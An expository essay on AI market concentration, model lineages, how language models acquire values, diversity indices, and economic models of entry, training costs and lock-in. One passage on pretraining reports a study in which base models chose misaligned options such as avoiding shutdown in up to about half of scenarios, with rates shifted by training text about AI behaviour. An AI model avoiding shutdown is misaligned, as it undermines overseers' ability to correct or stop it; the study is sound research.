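# Increasing returns, market concentration and the diversity of AI lineages

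## AI lineages, value systems and how their diversity is counted

Large language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to continue it, and that developers then train further to act as assistants. Building a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more user costs little, which tends to give an advantage to whichever company already sells the most. Economists speak of increasing returns when an option becomes cheaper or better as more people produce or use it, and markets with strong increasing returns often end with few sellers. This raises a concern for AI that it does not raise for a product like cement, because a language model recommends some things, refuses others and favours some positions, openly or not, on the questions people bring to it. Some people therefore hope that many lines of AI models with different values will coexist, so that a mistake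 in one set of values does not affect everyone. Whether the market can support this diversity depends a good deal on what one counts when measuring it.

### Lineages

A lineage is a line of AI models linked by descent. The most obvious form of descent is through the weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and make up the finished model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune them (train them further on new data), add an adapter (a small set of extra weights), quantize them (store them at lower precision to run on cheaper machines) or merge them with another model's weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One of the smaller family trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language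 model by IBM, and includes 146 derivatives over five generations, many of them by outside developers. Thirteen of Granite's eighteen direct derivatives were quantizations, and only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own.

One model can also descend from another through the other's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, and the student can acquire the teacher's values as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that this can happen even when the training material contains no opinion questions. Successive models from one developer also form a lineage, even if they start from fresh weights, because much the same staff, data, methods and aims go into each.

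Lines of descent between models do not form a clean tree. A merged model has at least two parents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, and about one per cent of the training text for some of them came from models by OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and others. Whether that makes them descendants is a matter of degree. Models that are close in the tree are not necessarily alike, either. Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata (licence, language, task and so on) and found that two children of one parent were more alike, on average, than parent and child, apparently because people who fine-tune models tend to change the same things in the same direction. Metadata is very different from values, but a family tree alone evidently cannot show how different two models are.

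### How a model comes by its values

A model's value system is the stable pattern of priorities and judgements that shows in what it recommends, refuses and does. Researchers mostly measure it one part at a time. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked their models 550 questions on eleven topics (one question was whether to stop immigration) and had GPT-4o classify each answer as support, neutral or opposition. They took the average probabilities of these stances on each topic as the model's value on that topic. This method describes a model's stances but not its whole value system, because it doesn't capture how the model behaves over a long task.

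The word "stable" also matters, because a leaning that one instruction can reverse is hardly a value system. Liu and colleagues trained models to lean Republican, Democratic or neither, then tried to flip their survey answers. Under one intervention at the time of use, the override, the flip rate was 58% for models that had been neutral throughout training and 2% for models that had leaned Republican throughout.

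A model's values begin to form in the first, large training run, which produces a base model that can only continue text. Tice and colleagues tested whether base models are neutral by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the material about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. This fell to 9% when synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text. Documents about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%, though only on questions close to those documents.

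Tice and colleagues then gave all the models identical further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. The text used to train a base model therefore still affects its behaviour after further training, but not always in the way one would predict.

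It can enter a second time by way of the reward model, a program that scores answers according to human preferences and towards whose high scores developers train the assistant. In the standard mathematics of this training, the finished model gives an answer y to a prompt with probability

P(y) ∝ B(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where B(y) is the probability that the base model gave to the answer, r(y) is the reward, and β sets how much the reward counts. The base model stands openly in the first factor. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that it is present in the second factor as well, because developers make reward models out of language models.

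Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family (its parameters are published for others to run and modify), or on Gemma, Google's family. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early but never closed. Roughly 100,000 were enough to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. One-word answers are limited evidence of a model's values, but the same split appeared across 54 wordings of the question.

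Most of the visible change happens in post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, followed by preference optimization, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout both stages and found that fine-tuning largely sets the models' stances, and does so quickly. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, gained 38 percentage points of neutrality on immigration and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Preference optimization then changed little, because the better and worse answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose paired answers differed in values, preference optimization did change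 the models' values.

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate a leaning in its training data. Liu and colleagues mixed the majority answers of two demographic groups in known proportions and trained models on the mixture using five training sequences. On the questions that the training covered, all five produced models that leaned further towards the group with the larger share than the mixture did. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced this effect. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed the leaning, whereas direct preference optimization, a common method, left it nearly unchanged.

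A constitution, also called a model specification, is a written statement of the values and conduct that a developer wants to train a model to have. Examples include Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains detailed rules and worked examples. A constitution affects a model only when someone turns it into training material. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

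*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a fuller training sequence. The model first trains on synthetic documents. It then learns to give the same answers without the constitution as it gave when the constitution was in its context. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which a judge scores its answers against the constitution.

How well a model adopts its constitution depends on the constitution's wording and on the base model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who the model is rather than set rules for particular situations, and reports weaker results on Qwen than on Gemma. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) links differences in behaviour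 among models to defects in the specifications. A constitution is therefore evidence of the values a developer wants, which may differ from the value system the model ends up with.

### Companies, lineages and value systems

Calling the AI market concentrated can mean that few companies sell models, that the models on sale come from few independent lineages, or that those models have few value systems among them. These conditions often occur together and are easily confused, but for any two of them, one can hold without the other.

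The number of companies developing AI models can differ from the number of lineages. Many developers work on the Granite family, which is a single lineage, so counting companies would overstate how independent its models are. It would understate the independence of the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models, which came from one developer but belong to two lineages.

One base model can yield different value systems when it receives different post-training. A Llama model became neutral on immigration when Bhatia and colleagues trained it on WildChat, but moved 15 percentage points towards support when they trained it instead on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The example is slightly imperfect because WildChat consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, which makes GPT-3.5 a second parent of the WildChat model, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from those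 conversations. *Open Character Training* (2025) varied the values more deliberately, using hand-written constitutions to train eleven different personas into one Llama model. It repeated the procedure on Qwen and Gemma, which shows that several lineages can also be trained towards one character. All three models were small, and the persistent differences between base models that Christian and colleagues measured suggest that such convergence would be incomplete.

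The number of AI companies can differ from the number of value systems. Anthropic has released its constitution under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking. If ten rival companies adopted it, the market would have many sellers but, to the extent that training succeeded, something close to one set of values. One company could also train several characters with different values and sell them all. The technique allows this, whether or not it makes commercial sense.

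### Why anyone should want several

One argument for diversity is that nobody has established which values are right, so a world that relies on one lineage depends on one developer's guess and on that developer's success in training a model to hold those values. If there are several lineages and one goes wrong, people can compare it with the others and switch to them. A related argument is that diverse systems can check one another. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes work by Hector Zenil and others, who hold that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI and who want systems with different goals to restrain one another's extremes. However, their experiment assigned roles to models through prompts, so it tested diverse instructions more than diverse lineages.

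The case for diversity as a hedge against wrong values needs a further premise, which its proponents do not always state. Suppose that one value system in ten is right. A single lineage then has one chance in ten of being right, while a large number of lineages chosen at random would put about a tenth of all influence behind the right values. The expected share is the same in both cases, and diversity only narrows the spread of outcomes. Diversity is better than a single lineage if holders of the right values can turn a small share of influence into more than a small share of the value, by trading for what they care about most or by persuading the others.

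*The value of moral diversity*, by the research organisation Forethought, builds that premise into a series of simple models. They are used to estimate how many powerholders (the people who collectively shape the future after a rapid advance in AI) would give the best chance of a nearly ideal outcome. The estimate is about 10,000 to one million. Some copies of the text print this range as "104 to 106" because they have lost the superscripts in 10⁴ and 10⁶.

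The central model divides people into "bodhisattvas", who hold the correct values and devote most of their resources to them; "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible; and "easygoers", who care little about distant galaxies and leave them cheap to buy. The value achieved is B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If these occur at rates p and q among N randomly chosen powerholders, the expected value is

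p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

With both rates at one in 10,000, that comes to about 9% of the possible value for 1,000 powerholders, 43% for 10,000 and 50% for 100,000, after which more powerholders add almost nothing. The plateau depends on the rates, and Forethought's guess for the rate of bodhisattvas ranges from one person in four to one in a million.

A second model concerns goods that everybody values a little. If each person values a unit of such a good at a fraction m of a unit of their private good, a deal in which everyone contributes is worthwhile only when N, the number of people, is at least 1/m. Forethought thinks m could plausibly be as low as one in a million, which again puts the plateau near a million people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively concludes that power should be spread relatively widely. Adding "destroyers", people who could each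 wreck everything alone, to the central model lowers the best number of people to about 10,000, though Forethought considers such unilateral power rather unlikely.

The estimate assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly selected living humans, that the correct values are linear in resources, so that twice the resources produce twice the value, and that powerholders can make and keep bargains. Forethought admits that the figures are very sensitive to guesses. The estimate also leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to put worse people in power, and Forethought believes the true optimum is higher.

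This estimate concerns powerholders and does not imply a need for 10,000 AI lineages. A powerholder owns resources, has its own ends and can bargain, whereas a lineage is, for now, a line of products that its developer can retrain or withdraw. One lineage can also serve millions of people who disagree. Lineages would count as powerholders only if AI systems came to hold resources and use them to pursue their own ends. Lineages still affect the estimate indirectly, because it assumes that powerholders reflect with some independence, and people who all take moral advice from the same model may hold fewer distinct views.

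### Counting

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. A market of five companies with 20% each has an HHI of 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, or 2,000 if the shares are squared as percentages, as competition authorities usually do. If customers' requests follow market shares, the index is also the probability that two requests picked at random went to the same company.

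The inverse of the HHI, 1/HHI, is the effective number of companies, which is how many equally sized companies would give the same HHI. Here it is 5. If one company held 80% of the market and the other four held 5% each, the HHI would be 0.65 and the effective number about 1.5, which seems a fair description of such a market.

For values the index has an obvious defect, which is that it treats any two companies as having nothing in common. Ecologists had the same trouble with species. By the usual indices, as Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complained, six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different animals. Their remedy is to give each pair of species i and j a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and to compute

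D = 1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of species i and the sum runs over all pairs, including each species with itself. The sum is the expected similarity of two individuals picked at random, and D is again an effective number. When distinct species have no similarity at all, D reduces to 1/HHI.

If the five companies' models are wholly distinct, D = 5. Suppose instead that four of them resemble one another at 0.8 and the fifth resembles none. Of the 25 ordered pairs, five pair a company with itself and count 1 each, twelve are among the four similar companies and count 0.8 each, and the other eight count 0, for a total of 14.6. Each pair has weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected similarity is 0.584. Its reciprocal, D, is about 1.7, which means the five equal companies supply fewer than two effective value systems.

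The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) uses the same number for different species of one genus. At 0.5 the score would be about 2.3. At 1.0, four of the five would count as selling the same thing, so the score would be about 1.5, the same as for a market of two companies with shares of 80% and 20%.

Equal shares also no longer give the greatest diversity. Leinster and Meckes imagine a pond with two very similar species of frog and one of newt. If each species made up a third of the population, two-thirds of the animals would be frogs, so the pond is most diverse when closer to half are newts. In the AI example, D reaches its maximum of about 2.2 when the unusual company holds about 46% of the market and the others hold 13.5% each. This raises the HHI from 0.20 under equal shares to 0.28, so a competition authority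 would consider the market worse, although somebody hedging over values should prefer it.

The result depends on which similarities are entered in Z. *How to partition diversity* (2014) points out that the same formula gives an effective number of lineages if similarity means shared ancestry, and of functional groups if it means similar function. For AI, entering shared descent in Z gives the effective number of lineages, and entering agreement in judgement and conduct gives the effective number of value systems. If no similarities are entered, the formula counts companies. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) already applies the measure to AI outputs, using the places that appear in generated images. For the values of rival models, the similarities have to be measured.

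D belongs to a family of measures with a parameter q that sets how much rare types count, and the formula above is the case q = 2. In the five-company example, D is 2.2 at q = 0, which gives rare types the most weight, and 1.5 at the opposite extreme, which counts only the most common kind of model. A high q is more suitable for finding out which values most users meet, but a low q fits the hedging argument better, since the lineage with the right values may well be small.

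## Training costs and the number of developers a market can support

How many companies can sell leading AI models depends to a large extent on what it costs to train one. If training costs F and serving costs c per unit (a unit might be a million tokens), a developer that serves q units has an average cost of

F/q + c.

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving it costs $1 a unit. A developer that serves one billion units has an average cost of $2, and one that serves ten billion has an average cost of $1.10. If two developers share those ten billion units equally, each has an average cost of $1.20. Together they spend $1 billion more than a single developer would, because each pays to train its own model.

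### Natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, state the condition in terms of a cost function C. However two firms divide the output between them,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

With C(q) = F + cq, this inequality always holds, because F appears once on the left and twice on the right. By this definition almost any software is a natural monopoly, which is a reason not to give the label much weight. Goldstein and Salib reject the label for AI, using the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another as cheaply as the first could. The example fits AI poorly, because a developer can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it can obtain. Their better argument is that F is small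 compared with the market, in which case training a second model wastes little.

AI developers also have economies of scope, which means that one company can make several products more cheaply than several companies could make one each. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into the fixed cost of the first training run, a much smaller fixed cost of fine-tuning for each area of use, and a low cost of serving. The same model can correct prose, plan holidays, check computer code and give health advice. A company that trained a model from scratch for health advice alone would pay much of the same fixed training cost for a fraction of the sales. Specialists are therefore more likely to fine-tune another company's general model, which makes their own models part of its lineage.

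Within a single company, too, a second base model costs roughly another F, but a second round of post-training on the same base costs far less. Training costs therefore limit the number of lineages more tightly than the number of value systems.

### Compute, data and talent

Vipra and Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. By September 2024 that lead had gone, but Vipra and Korinek still thought three inputs could push the market towards concentration.

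The largest cost is compute, or computing power. Over 15 years, developers of leading models have used about 4.1 times as much compute each year as the year before. Their spending on it grew more slowly, by about 3.1 times a year, because chips became cheaper. Scaling laws, the observed regularities in how performance improves with training compute, encourage this growth by letting developers predict what their money will buy. Epoch, a research organisation, estimated that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Korinek and Vipra suggest that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. If the $130 million cost grows 3.1 times a year, it reaches about $350 billion in 2030 and passes a trillion in 2031, so their date is slightly early. They also point out that no sector can outgrow the whole economy for ever. However, cost estimates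 like Epoch's usually cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs before it, so the real F is higher.

Good public text is running short, and many websites now block AI companies' crawlers. Korinek and Vipra cite one count in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. The shortage favours companies with private data, such as Google and Meta. Other developers can make up part of it with synthetic data, but generating that data takes compute, which adds to their costs.

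Talented researchers prefer to work at companies with a lot of compute, and new companies often have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. High salaries do not quickly increase the supply of these researchers, because the necessary experience takes years to acquire. A newcomer that hires from the leaders probably also adopts some of their methods, so the lineage it starts may be less independent than it appears. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, although they left because they disagreed with its direction.

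Despite this, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in 2024. Fourteen companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers to the same request. The best model had only about a 52% chance of beating the runner-up. By the leaderboard's formula, it would have beaten the original GPT-4, then 18 months old, about 68% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving the models.

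Korinek and Vipra doubted that crowded, loss-making competition among AI developers would last, because many digital platforms also went through years of it before one or a few firms took over. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while growth of the market increases it. Korinek and Vipra did not predict whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

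### How many firms fit in a market

A simple model of Cournot competition shows how the two forces combine. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In the simplest form of the linear version in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016), the price is a − Q/S, where Q is the total output of all N firms, S is the size of the market, and a is the price at which nobody buys.

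A firm that sells q units earns (a − Q/S − c)q before it pays for training. Selling one more unit brings in the margin, a − Q/S − c, but lowers the price slightly on everything the firm already sells, at a cost of q/S. The firm expands until the gain and the loss are equal. If all N firms are alike, so that Q = Nq, each sells S(a − c)/(N + 1) units at a margin of (a − c)/(N + 1). Multiplying these gives its profit before training costs:

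S × ((a − c)/(N + 1))².

New firms enter as long as this sum covers F. Setting it equal to F gives the number that fit:

N = (a − c) × √(S/F) − 1.

With a − c = 1 and S/F = 100, the market can support nine firms. If the training cost F quadruples while market size S stays the same, S/F falls to 25 and the market can support only four. If S quadruples as well, it can support nine again. The square root appears because each additional firm takes some of the others' sales and also reduces everyone's margin. If training costs grew 3.1-fold a year while the market doubled each year, a market that could initially support nine firms would support only four after three years.

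These figures depend on how hard the firms compete. If they sell identical products and undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving, which economists call Bertrand competition, nobody recovers the fixed cost F and only one firm can survive in the long run. Korinek and Vipra thought pricing in 2024 was close to this. The competition they observed is therefore poor evidence of how many developers the market can support once investors want their money back. Milder price competition leaves room for more firms, so a regulator who intensified price competition could end up with fewer lineages.

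Differences between products also leave room for more firms. Goldstein and Salib mention users who find the personality of Anthropic's Claude less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and suggest that customers may keep paying for both even if one is cheaper or better on average. A model's values could also attract such customers.

The formula gives the maximum number of firms, but fewer may be enough to deter entry. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium* examines a similar model and finds that a wide range of firm numbers can be stable if firms can recover their fixed costs when they leave. As more of the cost becomes sunk (impossible to recover), more of the low numbers stop being stable, because a newcomer that cannot get its money back is credibly committed to staying. A developer can resell its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent training a model that nobody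 wants to use.

Free entry does not generally produce the number of firms that is best for buyers and sellers together. Polo explains that a newcomer counts the sales it takes from existing firms as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer. In the example with room for nine firms, the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, after training costs, is greatest with four. An economist who looked only at prices and costs might therefore welcome mergers that reduced nine developers to four. The calculation leaves out any benefit of diversity as a hedge against wrong values, since customers do not pay for it. It also assumes identical products. When products differ, free entry can bring in too few firms, because newcomers cannot charge for the full benefit of the variety they add.

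### When developers choose the fixed cost

The formula treats F as given, like the price of a licence. But in some industries firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research, because spending more wins customers from rivals. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton called these costs endogenous and argued that they can keep a market concentrated however large it becomes.

Polo illustrates the argument with a small model of advertising, which works equally well if the firms spend on training. The price is fixed and leaves a margin m on each of S sales. Firm i spends Aᵢ on improving its model and wins the share

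Aᵢ^γ / Σⱼ Aⱼ^γ

of the market, where γ measures how strongly customers respond to such spending. Each firm also pays an unavoidable entry cost F. When every firm has chosen its best level of spending, each spends

A = γmS(N − 1)/N².

This is proportional to S, so with the same number of firms, a market twice the size makes everyone spend twice as much. The number that can break even satisfies

(1 − γ)/N + γ/N² = F/(mS).

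As the market grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. If γ is 1 or less, the number of firms then rises without limit. If γ is greater than 1, the number never exceeds γ/(γ − 1), which is three when γ = 1.5. With γ = 1.5, the equation gives 2.1 firms when the total margin in the market is ten times F, and 2.8 when it is a hundred times F. If customers ignored the spending (γ = 0), the same two markets would support ten firms and a hundred. In a very large market with γ = 1.5, each of the three firms spends almost a third of the market's total margin on the contest.

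Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust*, later found support for most of the theory's predictions. Markets without this kind of escalation had lower minimum levels of concentration, and the minimum fell faster as they grew. This is evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it governs AI, because food and drink markets are very different from the market for language models.

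### Which kind of market AI resembles

The fixed cost of training a model looks modest next to revenue in Goldstein and Salib's figures. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and some people have speculated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, cost more like $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib estimate that serving ChatGPT's more than 900 million users costs perhaps $5 billion, and they put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at over $13 billion. On these rough numbers, revenue minus serving costs is about eight times the speculated cost of training GPT-5, which would leave room for several such companies.

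Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that the leading developers run at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to heavy investment in research, development and growth. Much of this is the spending that Sutton was concerned with. A developer that stopped after one successful model would save a lot of money, but its model would soon be no better than those its rivals offered for free. The relevant F is therefore the cost of remaining competitive, which includes more than a single training run.

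Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI and a $30 billion round for Anthropic, both in February 2026. OpenAI's round was about 110 times the speculative estimate of what GPT-5 cost to train. The companies may not have spent this money yet, and a good part of it will pay for machines that serve customers. Even so, rounds this large suggest that a billion dollars is not enough to secure a lasting place in the market.

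Costs have risen along with sales. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue alone was more than four times that, and by March 2026 it was running at over $25 billion a year. If the guess about GPT-5 is right, the cost of a leading training run rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. An ordinary fixed cost would have stayed the same as the market grew, so AI looks more like Sutton's case. But two cost figures, one of them a guess, are too little evidence to be sure, and costs would also have risen if useful models had simply become more expensive to build, leaving developers no choice but to spend more.

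Sutton's result also holds only if customers respond strongly to quality. The LMSYS scores suggest that customers may not respond strongly for everyday requests, since users would have preferred the original GPT-4 in about a third of comparisons with the best model of September 2024. They probably respond much more strongly when they want a model to do long, difficult work that an older model cannot finish. Escalation is therefore more likely to limit the number of developers at the frontier (the most capable models at any time) than the number selling models for ordinary tasks.

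Korinek and Vipra think that the shrinking number of developers the market can support played an important part in three deals between large technology companies and AI developers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

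Goldstein and Salib's own picture of a competitive future also depends on training costs eventually ceasing to rise. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and a profit margin of about 1%, charging little more than it costs to run their models. Each company would have about $100 billion a year left after running costs. If that also has to cover training, the four can survive only as long as none of them needs to spend more than that to keep up.

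### Serving costs and chips

Treating c as constant leaves out some economies of scale. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for many requests at once, which is called batching. If a reading costs r and serves B requests, each request costs r/B plus the cost of its own computation. Going from one request at a time to ten saves 90% of r per request, while going from a hundred to a thousand saves less than 1% of r. Batching therefore puts a very small provider at a disadvantage, since it has few requests to combine, but gives a huge provider little advantage over a large one.

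Utilisation, the share of time that hardware is busy, has a more lasting effect. A provider whose chips are busy 30% of the time pays twice as much for hardware per token as one whose chips are busy 60% of the time. Newcomers can reduce the gap by renting from a cloud company that pools demand from many customers, though they also pay the cloud company's margin.

Established developers may also have cheaper hardware because they bought it earlier. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) models a newcomer that buys Nvidia's latest chips in 2026, when memory is scarce and expensive. The newcomer's full cost is $0.174 per petabyte of data delivered, compared with $0.054 for an incumbent running older chips it has already paid off. At any price between the two, the incumbent makes a profit and the newcomer loses money for the life of its hardware.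 With the next generation of chips, in 2027, the newcomer's cost falls from 3.2 times the incumbent's to about twice.

These are model estimates rather than measurements. The comparison matters most while the old chips can meet demand. An incumbent that needs more capacity also has to buy new chips, and no one will install them unless the price eventually covers their cost. This should give newcomers some protection in a fast-growing market.

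The supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors most developers use for training. The figure excludes Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs. A dominant supplier with high margins raises F for all its customers, but does not by itself determine how many customers there will be. It has more influence in a shortage, when it can choose whom to supply. The American Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about how Nvidia makes such choices.

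Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all worked on their own chips. Goldstein and Salib consider Google's chips a real challenge to Nvidia, and the competition may lower prices. However, the companies best able to avoid paying Nvidia's prices are already very large, and smaller developers depend on them for cloud computing and investment. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI while building competing models itself. The number of developers can therefore overstate how many can act independently.

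### Catching up and keeping up

Even so, new companies have reached the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third on the LMSYS leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Goldstein and Salib add that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

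These cases count against the idea that incumbents' data and talent keep newcomers out. They are not evidence that F is low, because xAI had a very rich founder and close ties to the social network X. The market is also not contestable in the strict economic sense, which requires that a firm can enter and leave without losing its investment.

Matching a level of performance that others have already reached is much cheaper than reaching it first. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made V3 possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now repeat the result for about the same sum. They also cite Epoch researchers' estimate that better training methods halve the cost of a given level of performance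 about every eight months. At that rate, a cost of $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million in the roughly 21 months between the two models, still far more than DeepSeek reported. Training on a rival's outputs can reduce the cost of catching up further.

Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that performance follows a power law in compute, so a developer needs many times more compute for a moderate improvement. For instance, if a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to compute to the power of 0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute has an error only about 12% larger. A developer that spends much less than the leader can therefore sell a model that is nearly as good, at least for tasks where a small difference does not determine whether the model succeeds.

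Any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap to reach, but a company that wants to stay close to the frontier has to match models that keep improving. If the leader's spending grows 3.1-fold a year, and the cost of a given level of performance halves every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall each year), matching last year's best model would cost 1/(3.1 × 2.8), or about a ninth, of what the leader spends on this year's. Matching the best model of six months ago would still cost about a third.

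Because these are constant fractions of a growing sum, the follower's costs grow as fast as the leader's. If the leader's spending had kept growing at the same rate from $130 million in 2023, it would have reached about $1.2 billion in 2025, and a company one year behind would have spent about $140 million. By 2030, a company one year behind would need about $40 billion, although it could reproduce the best model of 2025 for about $7 million. The trends will probably not last that long, but the follower's costs will stop rising only if the leader's spending slows or methods improve faster.

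If followers can cheaply catch up with the leader, the number of companies at the frontier can fall, even though many may sell older capabilities. Customers whose work an older model can do will buy from a follower for little more than it costs to run the model. The leader can charge a premium only for tasks that followers' models cannot yet do. It has to recover the growing fixed cost of training, F, in the short time before followers catch up, and few companies can expect to do so repeatedly.

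Goldstein and Salib think that having roughly four frontier developers, with fast followers close behind, is near the best arrangement for innovation, because the leaders earn enough to keep investing but their profits don't last long enough for them to relax. This arrangement is less satisfactory as a hedge against wrong values, because followers' models add to the diversity of values only to the extent that people rely on them. People may prefer the few frontier models for the most demanding work and the most consequential advice.

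## User data, switching costs and lock-in

Training costs limit how many developers a market can support, but they don't determine which ones survive or whether the survivors are the best. According to *Increasing Returns*, a Santa Fe Institute page on the economist W. Brian Arthur's work, Alfred Marshall noticed this problem in 1890. He thought that if several firms had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, but he could not predict which firm that would be. In the 1980s Arthur found a way to study the question by treating a market's growth as a series of individual choices made in random order. His model shows how an early lead can turn into lock-in, where the leading option keeps its position even against a rival that people would otherwise prefer.

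### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known version of the model is in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), and an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the reasoning. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, choose one of the two, and keep it. Half of them, the R-people, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-people, prefer B. Both technologies become more valuable with every adopter. For an R-person, the two are worth

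A: a + r × n_A  and  B: b + r × n_B,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, r is the gain in value per adopter, and a is larger than b. S-people have a similar pair of values with the preference reversed.

An R-person abandons A when B is worth more, which happens when

n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

To win over R-people, B therefore needs a lead in adopters greater than their preference gap divided by the return per adopter. If an R-person values A at 10 more than B, and each adopter adds 0.1, B needs a lead of more than 100 adopters. If S-people prefer B just as strongly, A needs the same lead to win them over.

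At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Once A leads by 101, the S-people start choosing A too, so every newcomer adds to its lead and nobody chooses B again. If people keep arriving, one of the two technologies is certain to become locked in this way. Wherever the lead stands before then, 201 R-people in a row would be enough to lock in A. Such a run is extremely unlikely in any given stretch of arrivals, but it has to happen eventually if the number of arrivals is unlimited, and ordinary fluctuations usually cause lock-in much sooner.

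With these numbers, lock-in takes about 10,200 arrivals on average. A lead of 101 is then only about 1% of all adopters, so the market is split roughly 50.5 to 49.5 when one side becomes unbeatable. Nearly equal market shares therefore do not prove that a market will stay divided.

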